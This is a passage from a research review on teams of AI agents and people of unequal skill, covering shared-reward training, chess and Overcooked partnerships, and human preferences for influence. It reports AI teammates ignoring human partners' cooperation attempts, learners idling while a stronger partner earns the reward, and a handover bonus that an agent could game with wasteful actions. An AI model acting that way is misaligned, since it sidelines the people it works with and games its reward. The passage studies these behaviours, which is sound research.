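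| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, hard problems (software engineering) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

On JobBench, each increase in team size helped. On the olympiad proofs, two specialists provided nearly all the benefit, and on the two computing benchmarks a team of eight did worse than one agent. The extra members may have been active in these cases, but the team would have scored higher without them.

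Output also grew more slowly than the team. On long tasks, lines of code rose roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Coordination grew from 12 to 30 percent of working time. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification, which fits the idea that extra members become redundant once the work runs out. N excludes the CEO, which makes growth look somewhat slower than it was. Lines of code are also only a rough measure of useful work.

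Much of the team's advantage came from writing more text in total. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much as the eight-specialist team, that agent recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the benchmarks where the team was ahead. Eight agents that worked independently, with a ninth run to pick the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

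Team size is weak evidence of whether the members were useful, because training penalised the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, even when it could have done better alone.

### Why the specialists kept working

Sharing weights lets each agent learn from the others' practice, which keeps every agent capable but does not give each one an incentive to take part. ReMA's two roles shared weights, and the same network learned to work under one set of instructions and stay silent under another. Shared weights are still one possible reason that Avalon-M1's specialists did not fall silent as ReMA's reasoner did.

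The search experiments by Feng and colleagues also give mixed evidence. With the common baseline, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 41.5 with shared weights and 28.0 with separate ones. The 3-billion-parameter team scored about the same either way, and the maths teams did slightly better with separate weights.

Deadlines probably made more of a difference. Suppose a program has 60 parts, and a strong agent can finish ten an hour and a weak one five. Without a deadline, the strong agent can finish all 60 alone, so the weak one adds nothing to the reward. With a four-hour limit, the strong agent can finish only 40, so the 20 that the weak agent finishes add to the reward. Avalon-M1 trained with a limit that rose from two hours to just over five, and in a typical step between 35 and 50 percent of attempts ran until time was up. ReMA's planner and reasoner take turns, so they can't save time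 by working in parallel.

A deadline helps only if the work can be divided. Avalon-M1's teams gained most on professional and research tasks that split into separate pieces, whereas ReMA's team worked through a single chain of mathematical steps. In some environments, the trainers also discarded attempts that earned no reward, to discourage teams from doing nothing.

Zarov and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, and they had no comparison run that trained a single agent with the same amount of computing. They acknowledge that the built-in CEO role and human examples in the model's earlier training may have shaped the hierarchy. Avalon-M1 does show that a team can learn a useful division of labour from one undivided reward. But because all its members run on the same network, it can't show what would happen to a much weaker model in the same team.

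### Unequal models that learn from each other

Some researchers train strong and weak models together without making them a team. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, two or more models answer the same maths questions separately, an automatic checker marks the answers, and each model learns from its own answers and the others'. After training, each model works alone. The same rule is used to mark every model's answers, but a model gets no reward when another gets a question right, so a weak model can't increase its reward by leaving the work to a strong one.

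Simply pooling the answers causes problems if one model is much better. Suppose the strong model gets 80 percent right and the weak one 40 percent. A pooled baseline would be 0.6, so on average the weak model's answers would score below it and the strong model's above it. The method corrects for this by multiplying the strong model's rewards by 0.4/0.8 when it calculates the weak model's baseline, which brings that baseline back to 0.4. It also doubles the weight of the strong model's answers when training the weak model, and halves the weight of the weak model's answers when training the strong one. Further limits reduce the effect of answers that the model being trained would have been unlikely to write itself.

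In one experiment, the models were two versions of Qwen3-4B, which have the same number of parameters but started at different levels of ability. These are their average scores over seven maths benchmarks:

| Training | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 78.9 |
| Alone, with twice as many of its own answers | 69.1 | 79.9 |
| Simple pooling | 58.3 | 69.1 |
| Pooling with the corrections | 75.5 | 81.8 |

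The weaker model scored 6.4 points higher than when trained alone and the stronger one 1.9 points higher. The gap between them shrank from 15.4 points before training to 6.3 after. Another standard method brought the weaker model to 71.7 points on its own, and against that baseline its gain from sharing would be 3.8 points. Simple pooling left both models worse than before any training, and the stronger one lost more. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, simple pooling again left the smaller one worse off than training alone, at 42.5 points compared with 46.5.

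Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, compared three levels of sharing, in which models exchanged complete answers, only the rewards used to calculate baselines, or only correct answers to questions the learner had failed. In their experiments, sharing only these correct answers gave the best balance between stable training and access to solutions the learner had not found. Each model otherwise trained on its own answers and kept its own objective.

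This last kind of sharing should help the weaker model more. If the strong model solves 80 percent of the questions and the weak one independently solves 40 percent, the weak model receives a solution it lacked on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of questions. The strong model receives one on only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent. In practice both figures would probably be lower, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

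Neither method teaches the models to work together, and a strong and a weak model can be a poor team even before any joint training. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on some tasks a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak models. They argue that the weak model ignores, simplifies or misreads the strong one's complicated reasoning. A mixed team that does badly after training on a shared reward may therefore have had the same problem before training, so a fair test would measure the team both before and after.

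## How well does a strong agent work with a much weaker one?

A strong agent can be a poor partner for a much weaker one, because many of its best actions work only if the partner follows them up well. Researchers have had some success training the strong agent beside weak partners, or having it predict what a weak partner will do next. Several of the resulting agents are worse at the task on their own but achieve more in a mixed team.

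### Self-play prepares an agent for its equal

Self-play maximises J(π, π), the return when a policy π is paired with a copy of itself. With a weak partner whose policy is π_W, the team earns J(π, π_W). Suppose a risky plan earns 8 if the partner does its part and 1 if it doesn't, while a safe plan earns 5 either way. A fully trained copy reliably does its part, so self-play settles on the risky plan. If the weak partner does its part with probability q, the risky plan earns 1 + 7q on average, so the safe plan is better whenever q is below 4/7.

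A gap in skill matters less in competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes only help the stronger agent. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1 when its partner errs.

Self-play can also produce private codes. Agents that trained together on the card game Hanabi learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. An equally skilled newcomer would misread that hint too, so a bad score with a new partner may not come from a capability gap.

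Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing *Overcooked* in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, and trained networks to imitate the players. One imitator served as a training partner, and another, trained on different games, stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in, and struggled even to match how well the first imitator did with it. An agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in. The pattern was similar, though weaker, with real people.

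Some of the failures were simple. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there for a soup while their partner filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, in which the learner was the weaker agent. When they trained a new agent from scratch beside a competent imitator, it let the imitator earn the reward alone and never learned to play well, except in Forced Coordination, which needs both cooks. The idling trap predicts this, and here the untrained learner really was less capable than its partner. The researchers mention the problem only as a practical difficulty and give no measurements. They solved it by starting the agent in self-play and introducing the imitator gradually.

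### Adding weaker partners to training

A strong agent can learn to work with weak partners if it trains with some. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each one at three points: before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions, which no longer changed. This method, called Fictitious Co-Play, needs no extra training to produce the weak partners, because they are earlier versions of the strong ones.

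The table gives the average number of soups that pairs delivered per episode across five kitchens:

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both agents trained with the same 32 partners, so the weaker versions account for the difference. When Strouse and colleagues varied the partners' network designs instead of their skill, the agent recovered only part of that difference, scoring 7.0, 8.6 and 3.2. The full method also did best in a study with 114 people.

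The last row of the table probably shows carrying. An untrained network contributes almost nothing to a soup, so an agent that delivers 8.6 soups beside one has mainly learned to work around its partner. That is useful if the partner can't cook, but it doesn't show that the agent would help a partner that could cook a little.

### A superhuman engine and a weak player

Chess allows a much larger gap. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) pairs a strong player, Leela, with a weak one, Maia. Leela is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with an estimated rating of about 3050, which is superhuman. Maia is a network that imitates human players rated around 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile.

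Each side in a game is a team of one strong and one weak player, who share the result. The researchers used two formats. In the coin-flip format, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. (*Tandem Training for Language Models* uses the same method to decide which model writes each word.) In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with it.

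Leela plans as if it would make all of its side's later moves. It may therefore choose a position that is winning with perfect play but in which Maia is likely to blunder. Hamade and colleagues built three agents to take Leela's place as the strong player:

- The *tree agent* is Maia with a search added, so it explores the future moves that Maia would consider.
- The *look-ahead agent* simulates the next two moves. In the coin-flip format, it averages its chance of winning over the four ways the coins could fall. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner would probably make with each piece. It has an exact model of its weak partner and, in the coin-flip format, of both opponents as well.
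- The *attuned agent* is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

All three beat teams led by Leela. The scores are percentages of the available points, with a draw worth half a point:

| Strong player's role taken by | Coin flip, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
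| Look-ahead agent | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned agent | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (coin-flip version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

The look-ahead agent won about two thirds of the points when it had a weak partner, but only 14 percent when it played Leela on its own. The tree agent almost never took a point from Leela in ordinary chess, yet it was a better partner than Leela.

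The last row shows that being weaker or more like Maia is not enough to do as well, since a team of two Maias lost badly. Resemblance may still help once an agent is strong enough. A version of the attuned agent trained only on Leela's moves, without Maia's, was much stronger in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5 percent against Leela, but it scored only 52 percent in the coin-flip format.

In hand and brain, a team of Leela and Maia took 60 percent of the points against a Maia playing alone. Leela's superhuman advice about which piece to move therefore gave the weak player only a modest advantage.

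### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent?

To find out how the adapted agents won, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move lowered the chance of winning for the team that made it. In the coin-flip games, the look-ahead agent's moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. But the moves of the agent's partner, Maia, lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the opposing Maia, which was the same program. Relative to the opposing team, the agent's team lost 0.21 points on the strong player's moves and gained 0.84 on the weak player's.

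An agent can create such a difference directly by either leaving its partner positions that are easy to play or tricking the opposing weak player into a mistake. Hamade and colleagues measured these effects separately by comparing positions that followed the strong player's move with positions that followed its partner's move. By this measure, the look-ahead agent increased the opposing Maia's loss on the next move by 1.38 points. It reduced its own Maia's loss by 1.88 points if the opposing Leela moved in between, and by 0.61 points if the opposing Maia did.

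Tricking the opponent and helping the partner both contributed to the wins, but tricking contributed more. A version of the agent that only tried to trick the opponent scored 62.5 percent, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0 percent. In a task with no opponent, such as cooking soup, the agent can only help its partner, so 57.0 percent is the better guide to how much this kind of look-ahead could improve results there.

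The other two agents relied less on immediate help. The attuned agent helped its partner no more than Leela did. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average than the ones Maia would have chosen freely. The tree agent still won because the opponents made larger mistakes. A team with a weak member can therefore improve its results even if that member's play does not improve.

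### Misjudging the partner

These agents were designed for a particular partner, and their advantage shrank or disappeared when the partner changed. Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100-rated Maia with a 1900-rated one on both teams. Of the six agents designed for the weaker Maia (three for each format), three now lost to Leela's team. All six agents designed for the 1900-rated Maia still won with the 1100-rated one, though mostly by small margins. The researchers suspect that agents designed for weak players make unsound moves to set traps that better players don't fall for.

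Matching the partner's skill level isn't enough either. The look-ahead and attuned agents each scored only 44 percent when the weak players were versions of Stockfish, a conventional engine, that the researchers had weakened to Maia's level. Stockfish makes different mistakes from Maia. In a more realistic test, the look-ahead agent used a general Maia model to predict partners that imitated 23 individual people. Its median score was 53.3 percent, and it won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the partners.

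Every weak player in these experiments was a program. Maia makes human-like moves, but it doesn't learn during a game or adjust to an unusual partner. A person might adapt to Leela and narrow the difference, or might be harder to predict than Maia and widen it.

### Finding the moves where the weaker player is right

The weaker player makes mistakes that the stronger one has to plan around, but it also sometimes finds the better move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied this with simulated human-machine chess teams. A 1900-rated Maia stood in for the human, and Leela, without its search, was the machine. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a manager program chose between their moves when they disagreed.

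Against Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40.0 percent, and a version of Leela about as strong as Maia scored 35.2 percent alone. A strong chess engine acting as manager raised the team's score to at most 50.1 percent. A manager that had learned only from game results and didn't see the recommended moves raised it to 54.4 percent. An "oracle" manager that could simulate both teammates and the opponent raised it to 79.9 percent.

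The expert manager would have scored 94.2 percent if it had played the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute its poor choices to the "curse of knowledge", because it judges each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. Leela makes much the same mistake when it plans for Maia.

They then kept Maia the same and used stronger versions of Leela and of the opponent. The expert and the learned manager both still improved on Leela alone at the smallest gap, but neither did at the two larger gaps, where the oracle still found large gains. The oracle rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that a much weaker player contributes through a few decisive moves that are hard to recognise.

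The oracle's scores are a generous estimate of what the weaker player adds, because the oracle chooses between two suggested moves using information about how the opponent will reply. With that information, a second option helps almost regardless of who suggests it, so another weak engine in Maia's place might have produced some of the same gain.

Deciding whether to involve a partner is easier when the partner's advantage is visible. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a person each control a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the target. On each turn, the model moves its own figure or gives the move to the person. Three models that solved nearly every maze alone involved the person at the start in 78 to 83 percent of games when the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, but almost never when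 it was as long as the model's or longer. Command R, which solved 22 percent of mazes alone, showed no such pattern.

For the three capable models, leaving the person out was therefore mostly a sensible division of work. The evidence is limited because there were only four human players, all of whom had helped write the paper. The models could also see the whole map, whereas nothing on a chessboard shows which positions Maia gets right.

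### When to lead and when to teach

A strong agent can also try to change what its partner does. In *ad hoc teamwork*, agents have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2010) and Stone and Kraus (2010) asked when a more capable agent in such a team should give up immediate reward to lead or teach its partner.

In the climbing game, leading a weaker partner to a better outcome can mean giving up points at first. Suppose the pair has settled on (b, b), for 7 points a round, although (a, a) would earn 11. The weaker agent always plays the best reply to its partner's previous action. If the stronger agent switches straight to a, the pair loses 30 points in the first round and earns 11 in each later one, which is worthwhile only if at least 11 rounds remain. The stronger agent can avoid the 30-point loss by first playing c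 for one round, which earns 0 and draws its partner to c. It then plays a, which earns 0 again and draws its partner to a. This route is worthwhile if at least six rounds remain.

Whether the detour pays off also depends on the weaker agent's skill. If that agent manages *a* only 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 8.4 points a round and the detour needs more than 12 rounds to pay off. If it manages *a* less than about 85 percent of the time, the pair should stay where it is.

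A similar calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. In the narrow-kitchen example, the second cook lowers the total from 200 points per episode to 180 at first and raises it to 300 after practice. If practice takes 50 episodes and all the improvement comes at the end, the pair loses 1,000 points during practice and then gains 100 per episode. Teaching is therefore worthwhile if the cooks will work together for more than 60 episodes, including practice.

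These examples assume that the stronger agent knows how its partner will respond. With an unfamiliar partner, it has to find out. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained agents with a mixture of partners. Some could follow only one way of doing the task, and others could adapt to several but not all. The trained agents learned to test whether a partner could manage a better plan before settling for the partner's own.

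Testing a partner slightly reduces reward when the partner is rigid. In a game of matching actions, the ConventionPlay agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds with a partner that would never change, while most other agents gave in within three. Across the tasks where some plans were better than others, Sriraman and colleagues report losses of up to 5 percent with rigid partners and gains of 10 to 50 percent with adaptable ones. The gain was largest in a manufacturing task where two agents choose among five ways to build an object. With adaptable partners in that task, ConventionPlay scored 53.7 on a normalised scale, compared with 14.5 for Fictitious Co-Play, the best alternative. Many pairs in the task got stuck because each agent waited for the other to commit.

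*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in a version of *Overcooked* where a counter divides the kitchen. Each of the six recipes needs an ingredient from each side, and each partner can make only two of the recipes. The partners make those two competently, so the gap is in their available actions. In training, adaptive partners first learn to work with scripted cooks that each make one recipe, and the final agent then learns to work with the adaptive partners.

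The NestRL agent succeeded in 77 percent of episodes with unfamiliar partners, compared with 28 to 41 percent for five other methods. Those methods had trained only with scripted cooks, so the training partners probably account for much of the difference. In a simpler kitchen, where every partner could make all three recipes, training with adaptive partners raised the same five methods' success rates from 35–56 percent to 68–92 percent.

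With limited partners, the NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and wait for its partner to react. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for partners that couldn't. In 61 percent of the episodes where its first guess was wrong, the agent switched to a recipe its partner could make. Only 21 percent of the episodes with a switch succeeded, and none of the others did.

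Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent based on the language model GPT-6.1, with no training for the task. It succeeded in 89 percent of episodes when its partners could make every recipe, because they could follow whichever one it chose. With partners that could not make every recipe, it succeeded in 33 percent of episodes overall, improving from 16 percent in the first episode with a partner to 46 percent in the fifth.

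## Do AI teammates trained to win sideline their human partners?

AI teammates trained to win often sideline their human partners when they can finish the task alone. In an *Overcooked* kitchen where either cook can make soup alone, four agents trained on a shared reward did not respond to most of their human partners' attempts to cooperate. It is less clear that a capability gap was the reason. In a battle game where the researchers knew each player's skill level, the agents left out players of their own level nearly as much as weaker ones.

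### Which moves count as cooperation

To define their measure of how much players rely on each other, Biswas and colleagues describe each action by the facts it requires, pre(a), such as an onion being on the counter, and the facts it makes true, add(a). Two actions by different players i and j form an *interdependence* if

add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k)

so player j's action supplies what player i's later action needs. An interdependence is *constructive* if the object ends up in a delivered soup and doesn't travel in a circle. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Two cooks who pass one onion back and forth therefore score nothing.

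The measure also counts unaccepted attempts to cooperate, such as when a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent never uses it.

Biswas and colleagues tested agents from four training methods. One is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the method of Strouse and colleagues. MEP adds a bonus for varied behaviour among the partners, HSP includes partners with their own preferences, and COLE accounts for which partners the agent is incompatible with. All four train the final agent mainly on the score it earns with its partners.

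The first test used a scripted cook in Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen around a long counter. Either cook can make soup alone there, but it's faster if one puts onions on the counter and the other takes them to the pots. The scripted cook put onions on the counter. COLE left 89 percent of them there and MEP left 76 percent, while HSP and FCP took none and their teams scored zero. An agent that ignored the onions because it was too good to need help would still have made some soup by itself, so the zeros suggest that the unfamiliar partner disrupted HSP and FCP.

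### Playing with people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study. Nearly two thirds had never played the game. The students played in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and in Forced Coordination, the divided kitchen that requires it.

| Agent | Average points, cooperation optional | Average points, cooperation required | Attempts unanswered, cooperation optional | Attempts unanswered, cooperation required |
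|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 56.9 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 44.1 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 60.6 | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 35.3 | 98% | 37% |

Teams averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 constructive interdependencies in the optional kitchen and between 7 and 12 in the divided one. The correlation between reward and cooperation was 0.81 in the divided kitchen but only 0.19 in the optional one. Squared, these correlations mean that cooperation accounts statistically for about 66 percent of the variation in reward in the divided kitchen and about 4 percent in the optional one. A designer who looked only at the score could therefore detect a failure to cooperate in the divided kitchen but would probably miss it in the optional one.

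The researchers attribute the agents' behaviour to shadowed equilibria, in which agents that rarely see a cooperative plan succeed in training settle for working alone. The problem may have been worse for FCP, the agent that ignored nearly every human attempt, because a third of its training partners were untrained networks that almost never leave anything useful on a counter.

The contrast between the kitchens probably overstates how often the agents turned down real offers. In the divided kitchen, a supplier who puts an onion on the counter almost certainly means it for the partner. In Counter Circuit, a player may put an onion down just to free their hands. Even in the divided kitchen, almost four in ten attempts went unanswered, perhaps because some suppliers put out more than their partner could use. Players in Counter Circuit rated their partners 3.33 out of 5, slightly above neutral,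 for responding to their attempts to work together. Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings are an unreliable measure of cooperation, but it may also mean that some of the actions counted as attempts weren't meant for the partner.

The study can't show that the agents ignored people because the agents were stronger. The researchers didn't measure how well the people or the agents would have done alone, and pairs with an FCP agent averaged little more than 20 points, the score for one soup. The four methods also date from 2021 to 2024, and their agents could not talk to their partners.

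### A reward for interdependence

If the score doesn't encourage cooperation, a designer can pay for it directly. In a preliminary trial, Biswas and colleagues trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents on

r = r_task + α · r_teaming

where r_teaming counts constructive interdependencies and α was 0.3. Over 5 million training steps, cooperation rose steadily with this reward and hardly changed with the ordinary one. The task reward was about the same under both.

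The trial tracked the agents only during training, so it did not test whether they would accept more onions from a person. The agents also receive the added reward for handovers whether or not they save time. An agent that could carry three onions straight to the pot could earn more by leaving them on the counter for its partner to carry. The rule against circular exchanges doesn't prevent this, although the steady task reward suggests that wasteful handovers did not hurt the teams' performance much.

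### Four agents and one player

A better test of the capability gap comes from *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with Wukong, an agent trained to win in all-agent teams. They lengthened its total reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match players in the top 1 percent. They recruited 15 people from the top 1 percent and 15 from the top 30 percent. Each person joined four agents against a fixed team of four Wukong agents and a program that imitates a strong human player.

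In a survey, these players gave the most votes to a high individual performance score, ahead of victory. They also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have "highlights", such as killing several opponents in quick succession.

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for the human's goals to the agent's own. The agent then maximises

E[ G + α · G_H ]

where G is the return from the task and G_H is the human's return from their own goals. When Gao and colleagues tried this with the program that imitates a human, the agent followed its partner around for the entire game. The partner did better on its goals, but the team won so rarely that the researchers left this agent out of the tests with people.

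They describe the problem as one of credit assignment. A good player achieves many of these goals without help, so an agent that happens to be nearby receives a reward for what the player did. To remove the player's own contribution, the researchers first let the original agent play beside the imitator and trained a network to estimate V_H(s), the return on personal goals that the human can expect from situation s. The *human gain* from an agent's action is then

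Δ(s, a) = E[ G_H | s, a ] − V_H(s)

Suppose the player can expect 10 points with the original agent. If the new agent protects the player and the expected score rises to 13, the gain is 3. If it just follows along and the expected score stays at 10, the gain is zero. The method filters out actions with zero or negative gain. It compares each remaining gain with the average positive gain in that situation and adds twice the difference to the agent's ordinary advantage. Half of the training used teams made up only of agents, to preserve the agent's ability to win.

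The baseline V_H alone can't explain why this worked better. Like COMA's baseline, V_H leaves the average update unchanged, and the agent that followed its partner also had a baseline for the human's return. The improvement more likely comes from the filter or from less noisy estimates. Following may also have been a correct response to the combined reward, since it helped the partner reach its goals.

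Players did better on all their personal goals with the agent trained on human gain, but won slightly fewer games:

| | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, human gain | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Participation rate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Performance score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
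| Resources collected | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |
| Overall preference, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

With the new agent, the less skilled group's participation rose by 0.18 and its win rate fell by 4 percentage points. If each person played half of their 20 games with each agent, each group played 150 games per agent, and the less skilled group won 51 with the original and 45 with the new one. A difference of six wins could easily be due to chance, but the drop is probably real, because the win rate also fell slightly in simulated tests of 10,000 games per agent.

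Comparing the two groups also gives a rough idea of how much the capability gap mattered. With the original agent, participation was 0.41 for the weaker players and 0.46 for players at the agents' own level. With the new agent, it was almost the same for both groups, at 0.59 and 0.58. Relative to the new agent, participation with the original had been lower by 0.18 for the weaker players and 0.12 for the equally skilled ones, so about two thirds of the weaker players' shortfall appeared even without a capability gap. The groups were small and may have differed in more than skill, but the comparison suggests that the original agent's main problem was its training, which never required it to consider a human teammate's goals.

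The original agent was rewarded for winning, but it also received small rewards for gold, kills and attacks on monsters. In one recorded game, it competed with its human teammate for a monster that provides resources, while the agent trained on human gain left the monster to the player. Some of the original agent's behaviour may therefore come from these extra rewards rather than the shared goal of winning.

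Gao and colleagues also made the trade-off adjustable by having the agent help with its partner's goals only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins but less progress on the partner's goals.

### Would people rather win?

One reply to these findings is that people may gladly give up influence for a better result. A patient would presumably rather have a successful operation than help with it, and a player in a tournament might likewise care more about winning than about contributing. If so, an agent that takes over is doing what its partner wants.

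The *Honor of Kings* players preferred the agent that involved them more, though their win rate with it was 4 percentage points lower. They received 5 dollars per game and another 2 dollars for a win, so the lower win rate cost them only about 8 cents per game.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar preference in a game where 287 people and a rule-based agent earned points by intercepting moving targets. The "Ignorant" agent chased the most profitable targets regardless of what its partner was doing. The "Omit" agent planned the same way but skipped any target the person was already heading for. Teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest when there were few targets, with the Omit agent's teams close behind, but the Omit agent's teams did at least as well when there were many. People chose the Omit agent in 65 percent of comparisons with few targets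 and 62 percent with many, while they chose the Ignorant agent in only 20 and 23 percent.

Across all the agents, a person's choice depended little on their own score or the agent's, but people tended to choose agents whose scores were closer to their own. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution.

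Their experiment also changed the capability gap directly. The "Delay" agent was the Omit agent with a pause before it chose each new target, which reduced its advantage over a human player. When there were few targets, people scored higher playing beside the Delay agent than beside any other. Yet in direct comparisons between the two, they preferred the faster Omit agent 77 percent of the time with few targets and 65 percent with many. People seem to have disliked an agent that took their targets, but they didn't want one that had been slowed down either.

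All participants received a flat 5 dollars, so a lower team score cost them nothing. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) instead paid people a dollar for every point they scored on average. The 241 participants played the card game Hanabi with two agents each. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that played at random. People reacted badly to moves that looked like obvious mistakes, such as discarding a card that the agent knew it could play. But the ratings measured how people felt about the teamwork, and someone might still choose a partner they found hard to understand if it earned them more money.

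McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, came closer to measuring how much people value influence over their partner. They trained an *Overcooked* agent with extra rewards for putting onions in the pot, filling dishes and delivering soup. The size of each extra reward changed at random between training episodes, and the agent received these sizes as input. After training, a person could steer the agent by encouraging or discouraging each task. The 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every dish delivered, played with a partner they could steer, one with fixed settings they could see and one with hidden settings.

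After adjusting for score, being able to steer the partner raised enjoyment by 1.39 steps on a 21-step scale compared with hidden settings, slightly more than the 1.23 steps added by each extra dish. Compared with fixed settings that participants could see, steering added about as much enjoyment as 1.3 extra dishes. When participants could choose a partner for their last round in a kitchen, most chose the one they could steer.

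In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people accepted a lower score in exchange for a more predictable partner. But participants had only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen, so some may not have known which settings were best. In Forced Coordination, where no soup could be made unless the agent did every job the controls covered, the vast majority encouraged all of them.

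Controlling a partner is also different from contributing to the work. A person could use the settings to hand every job to the agent and still value having made the choice. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played *Overcooked* with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to their partner, with no observable change in the team's performance. This suggests that people care which part of the work they do.

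None of these experiments asked people to choose between having almost no influence and losing far more often when losing had serious consequences. The reply is most plausible in that situation, but it hasn't been tested there. A little evidence points the other way. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people considered household robots with different degrees of autonomy and user control. The riskier a task seemed, the more priority they gave to keeping a sense of agency. But this was a survey, and someone who had watched the robot do the job better might answer differently.

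### Influence without a lower score

People often don't have to choose between being involved and working efficiently. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of a person and a robot working together, some sessions let people change the division of work by voice, with a language model interpreting their requests. In these sessions, people felt less constrained and more involved than when the system assigned their activities. They also finished sooner and spent less time idle.

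An agent can also become easier to work with by organising the task in a way that people understand. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) splits an *Overcooked* agent into a "manager", which chooses the next subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, and a "worker", which carries it out. The paper tests two versions, one trained with an imitator of human players and the other with the Fictitious Co-Play population, and compares each with an ordinary agent that had the same training partners. When paired with people, the two-part agents scored at least 18 percent higher. Participants preferred the two-part agent to its ordinary counterpart in 58 percent of comparisons for the version trained with the imitator and 65 percent for the other, and rated both versions as more cooperative.

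*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar result with 119 participants. An agent that adapts to its partner's strategy outscored two others, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than one of them. The researchers limited all three agents to the input speed of an average human player, which removed part of the capability gap.

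Even so, people did not always give higher-scoring agents better ratings. In the study by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, agents trained with the imitator generally scored lower than those trained with the Fictitious Co-Play population, yet people rated the imitator-trained agents better on every question. Different participants rated the two kinds of agent, so the comparison is loose. The result fits the researchers' suggestion that practice with human-like partners makes an agent's play feel more natural to people, even if it earns fewer points.

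## How do people change their effort beside a stronger AI?

People often do less of the work themselves when a stronger AI is there to do it, but they don't always try less. In one experiment, they typed far less and gave many more instructions. In another, they worked the controls more than people in all-human teams did, and their teams scored lower.

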